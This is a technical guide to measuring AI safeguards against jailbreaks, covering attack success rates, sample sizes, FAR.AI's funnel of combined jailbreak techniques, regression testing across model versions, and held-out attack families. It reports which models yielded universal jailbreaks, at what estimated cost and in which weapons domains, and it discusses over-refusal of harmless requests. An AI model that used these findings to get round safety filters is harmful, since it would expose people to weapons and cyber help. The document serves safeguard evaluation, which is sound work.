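Similar refusal-trained Claude models let through about 14% of attacks in the first experiment and 86% in the second. The models and questions differed somewhat, but the gap is probably due mainly to the choice of attacks. The first set included every failed attempt participants had typed, while the second contained only attacks already known to work on an unguarded model. The success rate against an undefended model therefore applies only to the attacks used to measure it.

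Five per cent of 5,681 attacks is still about 280, which would be plenty for someone who wanted an answer to only one question. The result is more reassuring about universal jailbreaks, since no single transformation got answers to all ten questions.

The false refusal figure is fairly rough, because an increase of 0.38 points on 5,000 conversations is only about 19 conversations, and chance alone could have moved it up or down by half. Even a low rate also produces many false refusals in a popular product. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day and 100 of them are attacks. If the safeguards stop 95% of the attacks and wrongly refuse 0.38% of everything else, they will stop 95 attacks and refuse about 3,800 harmless conversations. Only about one flagged conversation in 40 would be an attack, so a developer that banned accounts after a single flag would mostly ban innocent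 people.

### How many attempts are enough

If nothing gets through in 300 attempts, the true success rate may still be above zero. Call the true rate p. The chance of n independent failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The largest rate that the result leaves reasonably possible is the one that would produce such a run only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 300 this gives p = 0.99%. A good approximation is 3/n, known as the rule of three. At the usual 95% confidence level, zero successes in 300 attempts are therefore compatible with a true success rate as high as about 1%.

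Even a 1% success rate adds up over repeated attempts, as a grader's false alarms do. The chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, or about 63% for p = 1% and k = 100. A safeguard could thus block all 300 attacks in a test and still be more likely than not to fail against an attacker who makes 100 attempts. To show that such an attacker has less than a 5% chance of success, testers would need to show that the rate per attempt is below about 0.05%, which takes roughly 5,800 failed attacks in a row.

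A published attack success rate should state how many attempts it covers. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports misuse results as the chance of a break within one attempt, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1.4% for chemical misuse and 2.9% for biological misuse. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the tracker's prompt-injection results over 15 attacks, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 2.3%. The 2.9% and 2.3% are not directly comparable because they cover different numbers of attempts. If attempts are independent, 2.3% over 15 attempts is about 0.16% per attempt, while 2.9% per attempt is 36% over 15.

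These formulas are weak because they assume that attempts are independent. In one set of results from Gray Swan's public competitions, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of the messages succeeded. If each message had independently had a 2.8% chance of success, someone who sent just 100 would have had a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. In fact only 1,179 people, about a quarter, ever succeeded. Some presumably gave up early, and some were far better than others. The formula overstates the risk from a clumsy attacker who repeats a hopeless idea and understates the risk from a skilled one.

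An average attack success rate of 1% could mean that every attack works one time in 100, or that one attack in 100 works every time. Repeating an attack helps only in the first case. In the second, the attacker has to find the one that works. To tell these cases apart, testers need to run many different attacks several times each, and they should report results for each attack.

### When to add trials and when to stop

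The requirement should determine the number of attempts. To show with 95% confidence that the attack success rate is below 1%, a team needs 299 attempts with no successes, 473 with one, or 628 with two. For a limit of 0.1%, it needs about 3,000 attempts with no successes.

The team also has to choose its plan before it starts. Suppose testers run 299 attempts, see one success, and decide to carry on to 473 in the hope of no more. Either plan alone would pass a safeguard whose true attack success rate is exactly 1% about 5% of the time, but the option to extend gives the safeguard a second chance and raises that probability to about 7.5%. More extensions raise it further. A team that wants the option of extending should set stricter limits at each stage to compensate.

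Stopping early is safer when the result is bad. If the plan allows one successful attack and a second succeeds on the ninetieth attempt, the safeguard has failed, and more attempts can't reverse that. The team may still want to finish the remaining categories, because the developer needs to know every weakness it has to repair.

Software can help decide when to stop testing. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a free tool built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). During a test, optstop keeps recalculating a credible interval, the range in which the true rate probably lies. It stops testing an item, or a whole group of items, once the interval is narrow enough or has stopped shrinking. In nine trial settings, each with about 200 questions run ten times each, it would have skipped between 57% and 97% of the runs. Scores from the shortened tests differed from the full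 results by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

These savings may not carry over to safeguards. All nine settings measured ability, and the lowest success rate was about 5%, whereas a decent safeguard should keep attackers' success rate well below 1%. An interval 5 points wide, the target in those trials, could not distinguish a rate of 0.1% from one of 3%. Below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, so the real interval must shrink to one point. By a cruder calculation than the tool's own model, that takes about 420 failed attacks in a row instead of about 85. Pilditch checked this adjustment separately because none of the nine settings triggered it.

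A safeguard team could reasonably start with what AISI's *Optimal stopping* calls shadow mode, in which the whole test runs as planned and the stopping tool only reports where it would have stopped. The team also has to shuffle the attacks, because if the weak ones come first, the tool may stop before it reaches the stronger ones.

### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, part of the *AI Security Leaderboard*, is a baseline test that outsiders can run on finished products. It starts from 67 known techniques, which FAR.AI can combine in more than 100 million valid ways. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red teamer chose another 500. They tried these on 360 harmful requests, split equally among five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

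Running everything on four models would have taken 2.16 million attempts, so FAR.AI used a funnel:

1. Every combination faced eight requests from each domain. It went forward, for that model and domain only, if it worked on at least four.
2. The survivors faced 24 new requests and had to succeed on half.
3. The remaining combinations faced all 72 requests in the domain. FAR.AI called a combination universal if it succeeded on at least 75%.

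The first stage took only 240,000 attempts and would have discarded few good attacks. An attack that succeeds 75% of the time has less than a 3% chance of getting fewer than four successes in eight attempts. An attack that succeeds 25% of the time has about an 11% chance of getting at least four, and it must then pass the next stage.

In the summer of 2026, the results were:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
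|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

The results for Grok and Gemini are very poor, and they may understate how vulnerable the models are. FAR.AI's automatic grader missed about 24% of the successful attacks in a sample that people had checked. With such a grader, a combination that truly worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fall short of the 75% threshold.

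The two zeros are harder to interpret. By the rule of three, finding no successes among 1,000 random combinations could still mean a success rate as high as 0.3%. Among 100 million combinations, that rate would give 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The cost figure depends on the same rule. It is identical for both models, and for biology on Grok and Gemini, where random search also found nothing, so it seems to measure how much FAR.AI searched more than how strong each safeguard is.

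FAR.AI could not switch off the safeguards, but it ran a baseline without any attack, putting each request to each model ten times. Grok answered 15 of the 360 requests at least once, so in those cases an attacker only needed to repeat the request. FAR.AI also recorded whether the service blocked a request before the model began to write, which is about as close as an outsider can get to a layer-by-layer comparison. Fable 5 blocked all of the requests at that point. GPT-5.6 Sol blocked most biological and cyber requests there but almost no chemical ones, so its protection on chemistry must come from a later layer, probably the model's own refusals.

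The biggest omission is that FAR.AI did not report how often the four products refused legitimate requests, so a reader can't tell whether Fable 5 blocked everything because its classifiers are accurate or because they are overly sensitive. There is some reason to suspect the second, since FAR.AI tested Fable 5 about two weeks after it returned with the retrained classifier that flagged more harmless coding requests.

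The standard also leaves out attacks that adjust to the target's replies, which FAR.AI considers particularly effective against the most robust systems but too expensive to run at this scale. It covers only chat, not agents that use tools, and the graders did not check whether the answers were accurate. FAR.AI describes the standard as a minimum. Failing it is strong evidence of a weakness the developer could have avoided, since other companies already use defences against these attacks, but passing it is much weaker evidence that a system is robust.

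### How a baseline misleads

Developers train safeguards on known attacks, so if the attacks in a baseline test overlap with the training set, the test mostly measures memorization. Holding back whole techniques, as Sharma and colleagues did, is better than holding back individual prompts, because a new prompt that uses a familiar technique is hardly new to the classifier. Choosing thresholds is also a form of training. Sharma and colleagues chose theirs by performance on their jailbreak dataset, and if that dataset included the held-back attacks, the result slightly overstates the classifiers' performance. The best arrangement uses separate attacks for training, setting thresholds and final scoring, and keeps the last group secret, as Gray Swan does with its test items so that they stay out of training data.

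Duplicates make a sample look larger than it is. Suppose testers write 30 attacks, reword each one ten times and report 300 attempts without a success. Versions of one attack tend to succeed or fail together, so a standard correction divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of versions of each attack and r is the correlation between their results. With m = 10 and r = 0.5, the 300 attempts count as about 55 independent ones, and the upper limit on the success rate rises from 1% to more than 5%.

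Duplicates also distort the count of successful attacks, because ten versions of one trick are closer to one weakness than to ten. The effect on a headline figure can be large. FAR.AI's launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 on cyber requests at $24, apparently by dividing the money spent by the number of jailbreaks found. The technical report's more careful estimate is $206, which discounts combinations that share techniques and adds the cost of confirming that a jailbreak is reliable.

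An average can also hide one weak category. Without a jailbreak, Grok answered about 4% of all FAR.AI's requests, but 19% (7 of 36) of the most technical ones about radiological and nuclear material. The higher rate matters more to an attacker interested in that subject. Setting the sample size for each category avoids this problem. Spreading 300 attempts evenly over five categories gives 60 each, and no successes in 60 attempts is still consistent with a true success rate of almost 5%. Claiming a rate below 1% in every category takes about 300 attempts without a success in each, or 1,500 in total.

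A total can also make a safeguard look weaker than it is in a particular domain. According to the launch announcement, $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain, yet the technical report found no universal jailbreak for biology, even among the expert's combinations. False refusals need to be broken down by domain too. Anthropic's 0.38-point increase in false refusals was an average over all kinds of conversation. The increase was more noticeable on chemistry questions, so it mainly affected chemists and their students.

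## Regression testing: has a safeguard got weaker?

A baseline result describes a system only as it was when tested. Systems change often, and even a change unrelated to safety can weaken a safeguard. A regression test checks for this by repeating earlier attacks after a change. It probably takes the least work of the four tests, because the attacks have already been found. Its results are easy to overinterpret, because a new model can block every old attack and still be easier to break than the old one.

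### How a safeguard gets weaker

A new model version is the most obvious reason a safeguard might weaken. Developers have to train refusals into each new model, and the refusals may not come out as strong. An output classifier can stay in place, but the new model may word harmful answers in ways that weren't in the classifier's training data. Detectors that read a model's internal activity don't carry over because the patterns differ between models, so OpenAI trains them separately for each one.

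Developers also edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. Some safeguards are little more than a sentence or two of it. OpenAI used to rely on extra cautionary prompting to stop its coding agents from overwriting users' work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company trained GPT-5.6 to be careful without it. The largest model in that family, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.83 for avoiding overwrites, against 0.88 for GPT-5.5. The two models tied on a combined measure that also required doing the task correctly, so a team tracking only that measure would have missed the drop.

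Moving a classifier's threshold has a more predictable effect. If a developer raises the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 to reduce false refusals, every attack that scores between those values now gets through.

Fine-tuning (training a finished model on extra data) adjusts the same parameters that produce refusals, so even harmless data can damage a model's ability to refuse. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), a study of security flaws in AI-written code, cites evidence that the damage is uneven across categories of harm, so a good result on violence is weak evidence of safety on cybercrime. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, list safety regression tests among the defences against attacks by people who supply fine-tuning data or ready-made add-ons to a model.

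New tools and documents can make a system vulnerable even if its safeguards haven't changed. If a shop lets its assistant read customers' emails, strangers can put text in front of the model, which makes prompt injection possible. Zhou (2026) points out in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* that updating the documents a system searches can alter its behaviour with no visible change to the application's code.

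A company that rents its model from a supplier may not know that anything has changed. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites Anthropic's account of three faults that affected Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025 while customers' connection to it stayed the same. One was a routing error that affected up to 16% of requests.

In all of these cases the system changed, but protection can also decline because attackers improve. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) collected ten months of dated conversations in which the jailbreaks shifted over time, and its detector kept up by retraining on its own labels after one month of human labelling. A fixed suite of attacks can't detect this kind of decline. A team that reruns it every month on an unchanged system and gets 98% each time has learned only that the system is still the same. To learn whether attackers have improved, the team needs new attacks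 or close monitoring of live traffic.

### Building and running the suite

1. Store each confirmed attack as a case, with the whole conversation, the system prompt and settings at the time, and the layer that should have stopped it. OpenAI asks its outside testers for full records of their attacks so that it can reproduce them.
2. Add close variants that use the same technique with different wording and a different harmful request. Attach a scoring rule to each case.
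3. List the changes that trigger a run.
4. Run the old and new versions side by side, with the same grader and settings, several times per case.
5. Compare the versions case by case, and apply release conditions that the team wrote before the run.

Test cases should come from real incidents as well as from red teams. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends building "regression packs" from both and running them before any update to the model, prompts, memory or tool permissions. It notes that stricter checks slow down useful updates, and suggests making them strict for tools that can do serious damage and looser for read-only assistants. Changes to thresholds and searchable documents should also trigger a run. A small scheduled run, perhaps nightly, covers unannounced changes.

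The suite also needs harmless requests, because a safeguard can get worse by becoming too strict. On OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-6 Astra gave safe responses to 99.8% of the most severe requests, up from 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but wrongful refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 1.1% to 2.2%. OpenAI presumably considered this tradeoff worthwhile, though biologists might disagree.

Running both versions side by side matters because the old version's published score may come from a different grader or an older set of questions. OpenAI reruns its earlier models for each new system card and warns readers not to compare the new scores with those in previous cards. If the old version no longer exists, a team can use the current grader to regrade that version's saved answers, which is a good reason to save them.

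Each case needs several runs, as in a baseline test. Twenty runs have about an 88% chance of catching an attack that works 10% of the time. The number of runs can also determine whether a regression shows up. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* compared successive models from several developers and measured the gap between how often their code worked and how often it was also secure. For Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot, the gap widened at the middle generation with 50 samples per task but not with one.

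A suite of working jailbreaks is also dangerous to keep, so few people should have access to it. Another reason to limit access is that engineers who can see every variant could repair the safeguard by blocking only those.

### A paired comparison, worked through

Suppose a team runs 1,000 stored attacks on the old and new versions of a system and counts a case as failed if the attack succeeds in any of its runs. The old version fails 20 cases and the new one fails 34.

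| | New version blocks | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version blocks | 961 | 19 |
| Old version fails | 5 | 15 |

The failure rate has risen from 2.0% to 3.4%. If the team treats the two runs as unrelated samples, a standard test for comparing two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.05. Chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in 20 if the versions were equally strong. This result is borderline, and a team under pressure to release could easily approve the new version anyway.

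But the samples aren't unrelated, since both versions faced the same attacks. The 961 attacks that both versions blocked and the 15 that beat both carry no information about which version is stronger. Only the 24 cases that changed do. If the update made no difference, each of those 24 would be as likely to change in one direction as in the other, like a coin toss. McNemar's exact test calculates the chance of a split at least as lopsided as 19 to 5:

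p = 2 × [C(24,0) + C(24,1) + … + C(24,5)] / 2^24 ≈ 0.007

Here C(24,k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of 24, and the factor of 2 allows for a lopsided split in either direction. The safeguard has very probably got weaker. The same data gave a borderline result before only because the cruder test ignored the pairing.

Like the baseline arithmetic, the test assumes that cases are independent, but close variants are not. If the 19 new failures were all variants of two techniques, and the five repaired cases were all variants of a third, the safeguard would have got worse against two techniques and better against one. That would not establish a general trend, though the team would still have found two weaknesses to repair.

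Random variation also produces changes by itself. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, proposes tracking the share of requests whose outcome differs between consecutive versions:

D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)]

where g_t(x) is what version t does with request x, such as answer it or refuse. In the example, D is 2.4%. The trouble is that D is rarely zero even when nothing has changed. With one run per version, an attack that succeeds half the time will give different results in half of all comparisons. Running the old version against itself shows how much change to expect from chance, and McNemar's test allows for it because chance should push as many cases one way as the other. *RADE* treats D as a way to find the requests that someone should inspect, which seems the right use.

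*V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, reports real counts of this kind. In 227 test set-ups, attackers compromised Claude Opus 4.6 at least once but never compromised its successor, Opus 4.8, in four runs. The reverse happened in seven set-ups. Opus 4.8's advantage is clear without a statistical test, but the seven set-ups where it did worse are still worth examining. Repeated runs also showed an improvement that a simple pass or fail for each set-up would hide. In the 176 set-ups where attackers compromised both models at least once, the average share of runs that ended in compromise fell from 95.0% for Opus 4.6 to 76.6% for Opus 4.8.

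An aggregate score lacks this detail. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says Astra refused 91.5% of requests on its cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but based on these figures alone, up to 8.5% of the requests could be ones that Sol refused and Astra answered.

### Sample size and the conditions for release

A team comparing unrelated samples needs about 1,140 attempts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the attack success rate from 2% to 4%, with the usual 5% limit on false alarms. Pairing, which means running the same attacks on both versions, reduces this to about 665 cases if 2.7% newly fail and 0.7% are newly blocked, roughly the pattern in the example. The reduction depends on the two versions mostly failing on the same attacks, which is reasonable to assume after a small change but not after a large one.

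"No significant difference" is a bad condition for release because a small suite can miss a real rise in failures. With 100 cases, a doubling of failures from two to four could never reach significance, so a team could pass every release by keeping its suite small. A better condition limits how large the rise could plausibly be. In the worked example, the rise is 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4 to 2.4. A team that had decided beforehand to tolerate a rise of at most one point could not release this version, because a rise of two points is plausible.

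Severe cases need a simpler rule. If a universal jailbreak for biological weapons worked last year, the developer blocked it, and it works again on the new version, one reproducible success should stop the release, regardless of the average results.

Statistical gates seem to help in practice, although the evidence comes from tests of ability rather than safeguards. *SAGE* (2026) studies agents that edit their own written skills and keep an edit only if it passes a gate. It measures what share of the tasks an agent could already do were broken by accepted edits. On one benchmark, OfficeQA, accepted edits broke 42.8% of these tasks under a simple gate and none under a gate that compared results task by task and applied a statistical test. The stricter gate did better in 19 of 20 settings and tied in the other.

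### What OpenAI reported in 2026

OpenAI's system cards contain some of the most detailed public accounts of regression testing by a large developer, but they leave out a lot.

For Astra, OpenAI set out to check that all jailbreaks from its earlier testing periods "remain covered". Unlike in the static jailbreak tests, it ran these jailbreaks against the model together with its production safeguards. The company found "no material regressions on the historical jailbreaks evaluated". Previously reported cyber jailbreaks and systematic variations on them produced no qualifying exploits on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. This is good evidence that the safeguards stop those jailbreaks, because Astra solved all of ExploitBench when OpenAI gave it the more permissive access reserved for vetted defenders, so a lack of ability can't explain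 the result.

It is also a demanding definition of success for the attacker, since a jailbreak that got Astra to explain half of an exploit would presumably have counted as blocked. OpenAI does not say how many old jailbreaks it reran, how often it repeated each one, or how large a regression would have to be to count as "material". Despite the clean result on old attacks, the same programme's search for new techniques found further jailbreaks that got help with developing exploits, which OpenAI then addressed.

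The GPT-5.6 card reports Production Benchmarks scores for the model without the surrounding safeguards, so they don't measure whether the safeguards got weaker. The benchmarks use difficult conversations modelled on real use, and the score is the share of answers that don't violate OpenAI's content policy. Most categories held steady. Gore, which covers graphic content and excludes help with actual violence, fell from 0.800 for GPT-5.5 to 0.708 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI acknowledged it as the exception.

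The card omits the number of gore conversations, but every gore score in its table fits a set of 65, so acceptable answers probably fell from 52 to 46 with Sol. Chance alone could easily produce that drop. However, the two smaller models in the family, Terra and Luna, scored 0.600 and 0.585 on the same set, which makes a real decline more likely. The three models before Sol scored 0.877, 0.831 and 0.800, so the gore score fell three times in a row, and each drop was too small to stand out on so few conversations.

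A gate that compares each version only with the one before it will miss a slow decline like this. Comparing only the first and latest versions can miss changes in the versions between them. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* found that such a comparison would have shown the gap narrowing for Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot and missed the widening in between. Comparing every release takes little extra effort and solves both problems.

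OpenAI also simulated GPT-5.6 Sol's deployment by having it write new final replies in past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5. An automatic labeller then flagged disallowed content. OpenAI did the same with GPT-5.5, so that any distortion from the method would affect both models' results. To check the method, it compared GPT-5.5's simulated rates of disallowed content with the real ones, which typically differed by a factor of 1.2.

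To judge which changes were real, OpenAI used Fisher's exact test, which gives the chance of a split at least as uneven as the one observed if both models had the same underlying rate. It counted a change as significant if that chance was below 0.1, and did not correct for testing many categories at once. Two changes were significant: disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and disallowed mental health responses fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. If none of ten independent categories had really changed, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, so one or both of these changes may be noise.

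A loose limit is defensible for a regression test, because missing a real decline is usually worse than investigating a false one. But it only helps if someone acts on the alarms. OpenAI judged that the absolute rate of sexual content remained low and that the model met its safety bar, but did not say what that bar was. Rates this low are also hard to measure. Even at the looser limit, reliably detecting a rise from 0.05% to 0.07% takes roughly 185,000 replies per model.

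The Production Benchmarks and the simulation both measure how often a model breaks content policy in conversations drawn from real use, not how well it resists attack. A model could improve on both and still become easier to jailbreak, or it could get worse on gore while its defences against weapons requests stayed just as strong.

### When the supplier changes the model

A company that builds on someone else's model has to run its own regression tests without knowing when to run them. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine AI developers disclose about changes made after release, which can affect the model's parameters, the system prompt, classifiers, tools, or the routing of requests between models. All nine developers offered dated or numbered versions, and five documented a way for customers to stay on a chosen version. None published enough for an outsider to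 confirm that the model answering requests was the one described in its safety evaluations. Some version names stay the same when the model changes. For example, DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" available from May 2024 while it replaced the model behind it several times.

Using a dated version is still worthwhile, but it may keep only the model constant, because the supplier can change the classifiers around it. Abraham and Bucknall propose requiring developers to disclose or retest when a system gains capability, when its behaviour drifts, or when they change a component. The last requirement would help customers most, because a changed classifier may not affect ordinary requests and so could go unnoticed. Testing may also create legal problems, because six of the nine developers had terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could discourage it.

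Customers can use cheap monitoring to decide when to run the full suite. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method that requests a single token and records the probabilities the model assigns to it. The researchers did this hourly for more than four months on 189 services from ten providers, and flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. They could not confirm that all 37 were real. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a similar method for services that return only text, which finds inputs where a slight change to the model visibly changes the answers. Both methods look for changes in the model itself, so they would probably miss a supplier loosening a separate filter, which the customer has to send attacks to detect.

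Several 2026 papers propose release gates for this situation. Chishti and colleagues want customers to write a "production contract" that states what the system must do, group their tests by type of risk, and refuse an update if any group falls below its limit. They tried this on seven Claude models, running 25 programming prompts three to five times each. Database and login code stayed stable across versions, but tasks requiring strictly formatted output often broke, a difference that an overall average would have obscured.

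The trial is too small to support much more. One database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed its tests one day and failed one of them the next, which Chishti and colleagues took as a hint of a silent change. With so few runs, ordinary randomness explains this at least as well. They acknowledge that they chose their limits by intuition and that nobody has settled how many runs are enough. Their tests also covered code quality, not attacks on a safeguard.

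*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a gate in regular use at a company developing a marketing assistant. Over four weeks the gate ran 38 evaluations across more than 20 internal releases, scored each on five measures and rejected two builds. The safety measure required the system to handle at least 95% of hostile or harmful test requests correctly. Both rejected builds had stopped citing sources, and the gate would have promoted them without that check. The study therefore provides almost no evidence about whether the gate would catch a weaker safeguard.

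A fixed minimum such as 95% can also miss a large regression. A safeguard that went from stopping 99.9% of attacks to 95.1% would still pass, although 49 times as many attacks now succeed. A gate needs a comparison with the previous version as well as a minimum.

The most useful idea in this group is to test the release gate itself. In *LLM Readiness Harness*, Maiorano (2026) removed key safety instructions from the prompt of a customer-support system and ran the gate on 60 tickets from each of two collections. The share of answers that complied with policy fell by 97 and 93 percentage points, and the gate blocked the release both times. Any gate should catch a fault that large, so a team would learn more by planting a small one, such as a slightly raised threshold, and checking whether its test suite is large enough to detect it.

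### Why suites go stale

Regression tests that reuse a jailbreak's exact wording are the first to stop being informative. Once a developer has that wording, it can train a classifier on it, and the safeguard will then pass the test whether or not the underlying weakness remains. Testing with new variants of the jailbreak delays this, as long as someone keeps writing them.

Scores also reach their ceiling. On one of OpenAI's prompt-injection tests, the defence's success rate rose from 0.649 for GPT-5.1 to 1.000 for GPT-5.5. OpenAI dropped that test and a related one from Astra's system card because recent models had saturated them, and *GPT-Red* describes the same problem with commonly used robustness tests. Dropping saturated tests makes sense for measuring progress, but less for catching regressions, since a fall from a perfect score would be alarming and the tests cost little to run. A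 saturated test can still easily miss a regression, though. If an attack's success rate rose from one in 10,000 to one in 500, 20 runs would have only about a 4% chance of including a successful attack.

Graders and scoring rules change too, and this can affect the score more than any change in the system. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, first counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack. A revised version counted only answers that a grader also judged harmful. Under the old rule, 44% to 46% of attacks developed against other Gemma generations counted as successful on Gemma 3, one of Google's downloadable models. Under the new rule, 4.5% to 6.7% did. A team that made the same rule change between two releases and compared the scores would report a large improvement even if the system had not changed.

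### Old attacks can make a new model look safer

Mitra's study also shows a problem that no amount of maintenance fixes. He used a program that evolves attacks against a chosen model and keeps a varied collection of the best ones. He ran it separately against each of four generations of Gemma, then tried each collection on the other generations. The step from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 came out very differently depending on the attacks:

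| Attacks | Success on Gemma 2 | Success on Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Collection evolved against Gemma 2 | 19.0% | at most 6.7% |
| Collection evolved against each model separately | 19.0% | 33.7% |
| 400 plain harmful requests | 5.2% | 11.3% |

A regression suite built from Gemma 2's collection would have shown attacks becoming about two thirds less successful, but fresh attacks showed that the new model was considerably weaker. The suite is misleading because the program selected those attacks for working on Gemma 2. A model with different weak points will nearly always do better on them, even if it has more weak points overall. The same caution applies to Astra's static jailbreak scores. OpenAI notes that the attacks in that test were designed to beat earlier GPT models.

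The figures for evolved attacks are rough. Mitra ran the program only three times per model, which is too few for statistical significance, and a stronger grader confirmed only 74% of the harmful labels in a sample it checked. Still, every run against Gemma 3 did better than every run against Gemma 2. Mitra's 400 plain requests caught the decline, although he concludes that static benchmarks would miss it entirely. Nobody had chosen those requests because they beat a particular model, so a good suite should include a neutral set like this alongside the confirmed attacks.

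How far old test results carry over to a changed model depends on the change. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, trained 150 small models to measure this. They took base models that differed only in the random seed of their initial training, gave each the same safety training, and recorded how often each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts worked. When two models shared the initial training and differed only in the order of the safety examples, their results on individual prompts correlated at 0.984. When the initial training used the same data but a different seed, the correlation fell to 0.811. The most effective of 91 attack templates was the same for both models in 67% of pairs that shared the initial training and 27% of pairs that used different seeds.

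The old attacks were still useful, since the most successful tenth of prompts on one model worked only about 7% less often on a model from a different initial training run. These models were tiny by current standards, and the pattern may differ in larger ones. Still, the results suggest that rerunning the old suite is fairly informative after a new round of safety training on the same base model. After a change of base model, they suggest using the rerun to check that old holes are still closed and putting most of the effort into looking for new ones.

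## Novel-attack testing: searching for attacks the safeguard has not met

A regression suite contains only attacks that someone has already found, so it can't reveal a weakness that nobody has exploited yet. Novel-attack testing searches for such weaknesses. An attack counts as novel only if the developers have not trained the safeguard on it, used it to set a threshold or made a repair because of it.

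Novelty is a matter of degree. A new cipher is only somewhat novel to a classifier trained on other ciphers. The strictest test uses a family of attacks (all those that work by the same mechanism) that the developers left out entirely when building the safeguard.

Secret attacks are not necessarily novel. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) keeps its attack set confidential but takes every attack from published research, practitioners' reports or community submissions. Developers can't train on the exact prompts, but they may well have trained on the techniques. A good score on this benchmark is therefore evidence of robustness to known attacks rather than novel ones.

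### Running the search

1. List everything that shaped the safeguard, including training data, the attacks used to set thresholds, and earlier red-team reports. Without this list, nobody can tell whether a find is new.
2. Freeze the safeguard. If the developer repairs it halfway through, the hours spent before the repair are weak evidence about the repaired version.
3. Give the attackers the target questions, the scoring rule and whatever knowledge of the system the threat model allows.
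4. Record the queries and hours of every attacker, including those who find nothing.
5. Reproduce each find, check it against the list, and measure how many target questions it answers and how much of the model's ability it preserves.

The attacks can come from the developer's own collection, from people paid to search, or from programs.

### Holding back whole families

The easiest way to get novel attacks is to keep some known ones out of training. Developers often do this by setting aside a random share of their prompts, which overstates how well a classifier detects novel attacks. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) measured the effect on classifiers that detect malicious prompts, using 18 datasets and four open models. It compared AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random attack above a random harmless prompt, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. Random splits gave an AUC 8.0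 to 16.5 percentage points higher than a stricter test that left out one whole dataset at a time.

The classifiers had partly learned to recognise which dataset a prompt came from. Between 28% and 44% of the features they relied on most were dataset-dependent shortcuts, which might include a dataset's typical phrasing. These shortcuts work well on new prompts from a familiar dataset but fail on prompts from anywhere else.

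Detecting a type of attack left out of training can be harder still. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) repeatedly trained a small language model to detect jailbreaks, leaving out one type each time. Performance fell most on appeals to ethics, the type least like the others. Three of the other types belonged to one broader group, so when one was left out, the training data still contained two similar types. How attacks are grouped can therefore decide the result. The sizes of the training sets also varied, which explains some of the differences between types.

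Other defences have done much better on unseen families. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that adjusts the internal workings of the model it protects. When its developers trained it only on plain harmful requests, with no jailbreaks, it rejected 96.44% of attacks on average, against 96.58% after training on three families. This is possibly because the defence uses the model's own recognition of a harmful request, which a disguise may affect less than it affects the wording. Both versions also refused about 10% of the harmless requests in a test for excessive refusals.

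*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tests a detector called AdvGuard on four families of attack that try to make a model reveal its system prompt, leaving each family out of training in turn. AdvGuard caught 99.98% of attacks from the omitted family on average and raised no false alarms. But all four families pursue the same goal, so they may resemble each other more than jailbreaks do. The harmless test prompts also came from the same pool as the harmless training prompts, the sort of overlap that *When Benchmarks Lie* warns about.

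Developers can also split training and test data by attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested some of their classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from red teamers whose work had never gone into training. This keeps one person's habits from appearing in both sets, but the test data may still contain tricks that other red teamers used in the training data. The attacker program that OpenAI held back for Astra's static tests served the same purpose.

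Holding back attack families takes little effort, is easy to repeat, and shows whether a safeguard has learned anything general. It can't show how the safeguard would handle an attack that nobody has collected. A held-back family also stops being an independent test if a developer sees a poor score on it and adjusts the safeguard, because the family has then helped to tune the safeguard.

### Paying people: Anthropic's 2025 programme

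A developer can find attacks that aren't in any collection by paying people to invent them. The bug bounty that Sharma and colleagues reported in January 2025 is one of the best documented examples.

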